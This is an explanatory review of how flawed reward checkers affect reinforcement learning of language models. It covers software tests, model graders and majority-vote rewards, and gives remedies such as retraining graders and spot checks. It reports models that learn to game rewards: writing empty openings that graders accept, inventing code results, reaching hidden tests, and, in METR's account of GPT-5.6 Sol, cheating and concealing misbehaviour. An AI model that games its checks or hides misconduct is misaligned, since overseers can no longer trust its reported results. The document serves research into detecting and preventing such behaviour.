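Errors that strike at random are much less dangerous, because a model can't learn to cause them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a random checker's usefulness in one number:

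J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

A checker that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, the difference between the two rates. A model trained against it still learns, mostly just more slowly. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

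In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checking errors that a model can learn to cause. They built these errors into an exact check for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty version accepted answers that were close but wrong. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, after which almost every attempt earned the reward and the model stopped improving.

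Other versions of the check accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, then reasoned mostly correctly, and levelled off at 64% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code it couldn't run and invent the result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training with the exact check produced 86% accuracy.

The starting error rate didn't predict how bad the outcome would be. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer rewarded fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm, probably because it kept pushing the model's guesses in the same direction.

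Rejecting correct answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones. When a check rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. This helps explain why answer matching has worked well in mathematics, where answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the answers they accept are correct at least 99% of the time.

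### Software tests

Software tests can reject correct code as well as accept incorrect code. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 hard problems in SWE-bench Verified found faults in most of them. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests were usually too strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems they required details missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features nobody had asked for.

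GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it had memorized details from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. A higher score on this benchmark may therefore reflect more memorization of the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In eight months, the pass rate of frontier models on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If the estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be legitimate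 solutions that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test.

OpenAI's AI-assisted review found that tests too weak to reject an incomplete repair were the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks, while its human reviewers put the share at 9.4%. *Checking the Checkers* cites a higher rate from a deliberate search, in which an automated attacker got a wrong repair past the tests on 28.5% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified.

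However, having few tests doesn't always harm training much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other a separate set of about 100 per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the copy trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the statistical analysis suggested that its true advantage was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

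The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained the model for twice as long. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. They looked like ordinary errors, each specific to one task, so there was probably no general trick for training to spread. A larger model might find one, and Zhang limits the claim to models of this size.

The outcome is much worse if a model can alter the program that marks it. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, a small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

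### Long tasks

Cheating also makes the newest models hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. By this definition, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, it obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

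| How METR treats cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though they come from the same attempts. The usual rule may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and judges from other evidence that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In other evaluations in 2026, agents acted outside their test environments.

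### Model graders

A model can fool a grader even when the grader can see the right answer and only has to compare it with the model's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run went wrong (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader accepted.

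They then gave ten empty responses of this kind, including single punctuation marks, to a range of graders. These are the results on exam questions from many subjects:

| Grader | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 9.0% | 15.7% |
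| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one, so choosing a bigger grader isn't a reliable defence. The low figures for o1 and Claude 4 are encouraging, but a model in training can try far more than ten phrases. In a later experiment cited in *Checking the Checkers*, five of ten training runs on competition problems collapsed after the model found something its grader wrongly accepted, most often an empty response.

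A model can fool a grader without writing nonsense. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a rubric. They had three stronger models mark the same answers but didn't use those marks in training. The marks from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while those from the stronger models rose much less and then levelled off.

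At each checkpoint, the three-member panel reviewed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. Early in the medical run, all three members rejected 39% of these new credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's judgements were wrong credits. It typically gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion or implied something it should have stated. A test of medical conversations confirmed the damage. The trained model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

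When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the grader, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new medical credits, with no upward trend. But judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to cover more points, but its answers had become less accurate, concise and relevant. The grader had mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric didn't penalise those faults.

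### Rewarding agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, developers can have a model attempt each problem several times and reward every attempt that gives the most common answer. At first this works better than one might expect, because many wrong attempts go unrewarded even when the most common answer is wrong. If three of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, the method wrongly rewards three attempts but correctly rejects five. In one study cited in *Checking the Checkers*, the most common answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the decisions about whether to reward an attempt were correct.

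As training continues, the attempts become more alike. If all eight give the same wrong answer, they all earn the reward, and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so nothing in the group corrects the mistake. In another run, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. In a third run, the model's accuracy dropped from 44% to 2.4%.

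*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal proof to this method. A vote among the attempts still picks the winning answer, but that answer earns the full reward only if a program can translate the problem and answer into Lean and prove the result. If the proof fails, the winning answer gets a small penalty, and the remaining attempts get small rewards and penalties according to how well they agree with one another. Only one answer per group of attempts needs to be checked in Lean, which limits the computation required.

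Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% across nine benchmarks when trained this way, the same as when trained with known answers, and 41.4% when trained on votes alone. Two smaller models trained this way came within 0.4 points of their results with known answers. So training can work without an answer key if something outside the model can confirm some of its answers.

Another test in the paper is harder to interpret. When models received the full reward for the winning answer even after the proof had failed, two of the three scored zero on the AIME. But by the paper's formula, this version always rewards the winning answer, just as plain voting does, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.3% on the 2024 AIME with plain voting. The difference must come from chance or from some detail that the formula leaves out.

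Lean didn't make the rewards perfect either. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a model grader. The errors came mainly from the translation into Lean, where a formal statement can differ in meaning from the original problem.

### What the remedies achieve

Better tests prevent some of these errors. In Zhang's experiment, the larger set of tests eliminated the inflated reward but improved the model's ability only a little. Developers needn't replace every test, because Zhang found that sampling 16 attempts per task before training was enough to identify where the tests would accept wrong solutions. Repairing the 18 worst sets would have removed about half of the reward given in error. In another study, cited in *Checking the Checkers*, tightening the graders for tool-using agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing legitimate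 successes. Hiding the tests also helps, but only if the model can't find them, and Sol sometimes got access to them.

Using several graders helps less than their number suggests, because they make similar mistakes. One study found that nine frontier graders provided about as much information as two independent ones. Researchers have proposed better ways to combine their verdicts, but the studies in *Checking the Checkers* had not tried these in reinforcement learning.

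Retraining the grader works well against known tricks. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution, marked as wrong, and the retrained graders then accepted almost none of the empty responses. In a separate experiment, retraining a grader on the tricks that had fooled it cut the average number of wrongly accepted attempts per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found responses that the retrained graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers would probably have to repeat the retraining as the model changes. DeepSeek did something like this when it trained its proof grader on newly labelled proofs, but that doesn't show how much the repetition contributed.

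An exact check can help even if developers can run it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth training step, and models that would have levelled off early kept improving. They needed an exact check at every second step to prevent a collapse. The models usually kept the trick that fooled the flawed check and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checks.

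Human spot checks can catch a common trick early. In the illustration above, about 2.5% of accepted attempts use the trick before training. If people read 100 randomly chosen accepted attempts, they have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trick appears in one accepted attempt in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Choosing carefully what to check can also help. In one experiment with self-agreement rewards, supplying known answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

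These calculations assume that readers recognise wrong answers, which is reasonable for an empty response but much less so for a research paper with a subtle flaw. There is also little experimental evidence. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that tested a defence against learnable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

### Progress in fields with weak checks

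In a field with weak checks, benchmark scores can rise much faster than real ability, especially if similar graders score both the training and test answers. Reported progress in medicine or science writing therefore needs confirmation from a measure the training didn't reward, such as ratings by experts who don't know which model wrote an answer. This matters less for formal mathematics, where the proof checker's kernel rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they are.

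Another worry is that a model rewarded for satisfying a check will carry that habit into other work. According to Zhang, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a model that learns to hack its rewards can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. The tricks a model learns can also fool graders that weren't used in training. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that were trained with a reasoning model as the grader and then produced outputs that fooled a stronger grader used only for evaluation.

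Models can pick up cheating from examples too. In one study, researchers first trained six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. This shows cheating spreading between models, which is different from spreading between kinds of task.

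Zhang's results are evidence that the effects of training against a weak check do not automatically carry over to new tasks. The model trained with few tests was rewarded for many wrong programs, yet it did about as well on new tasks as the copy trained with more tests. Zhang points out that those programs looked like honest mistakes, not cheating. That difference may explain the results of the 2025 study. If so, a grader that misses ordinary errors is less of a danger to a model's general behaviour than one the model has to deceive.

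METR reports that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. This is consistent with the worry about training on checks that can be fooled, but it doesn't show that such training was the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare Sol with a copy trained on sounder checks. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see, but it warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection.
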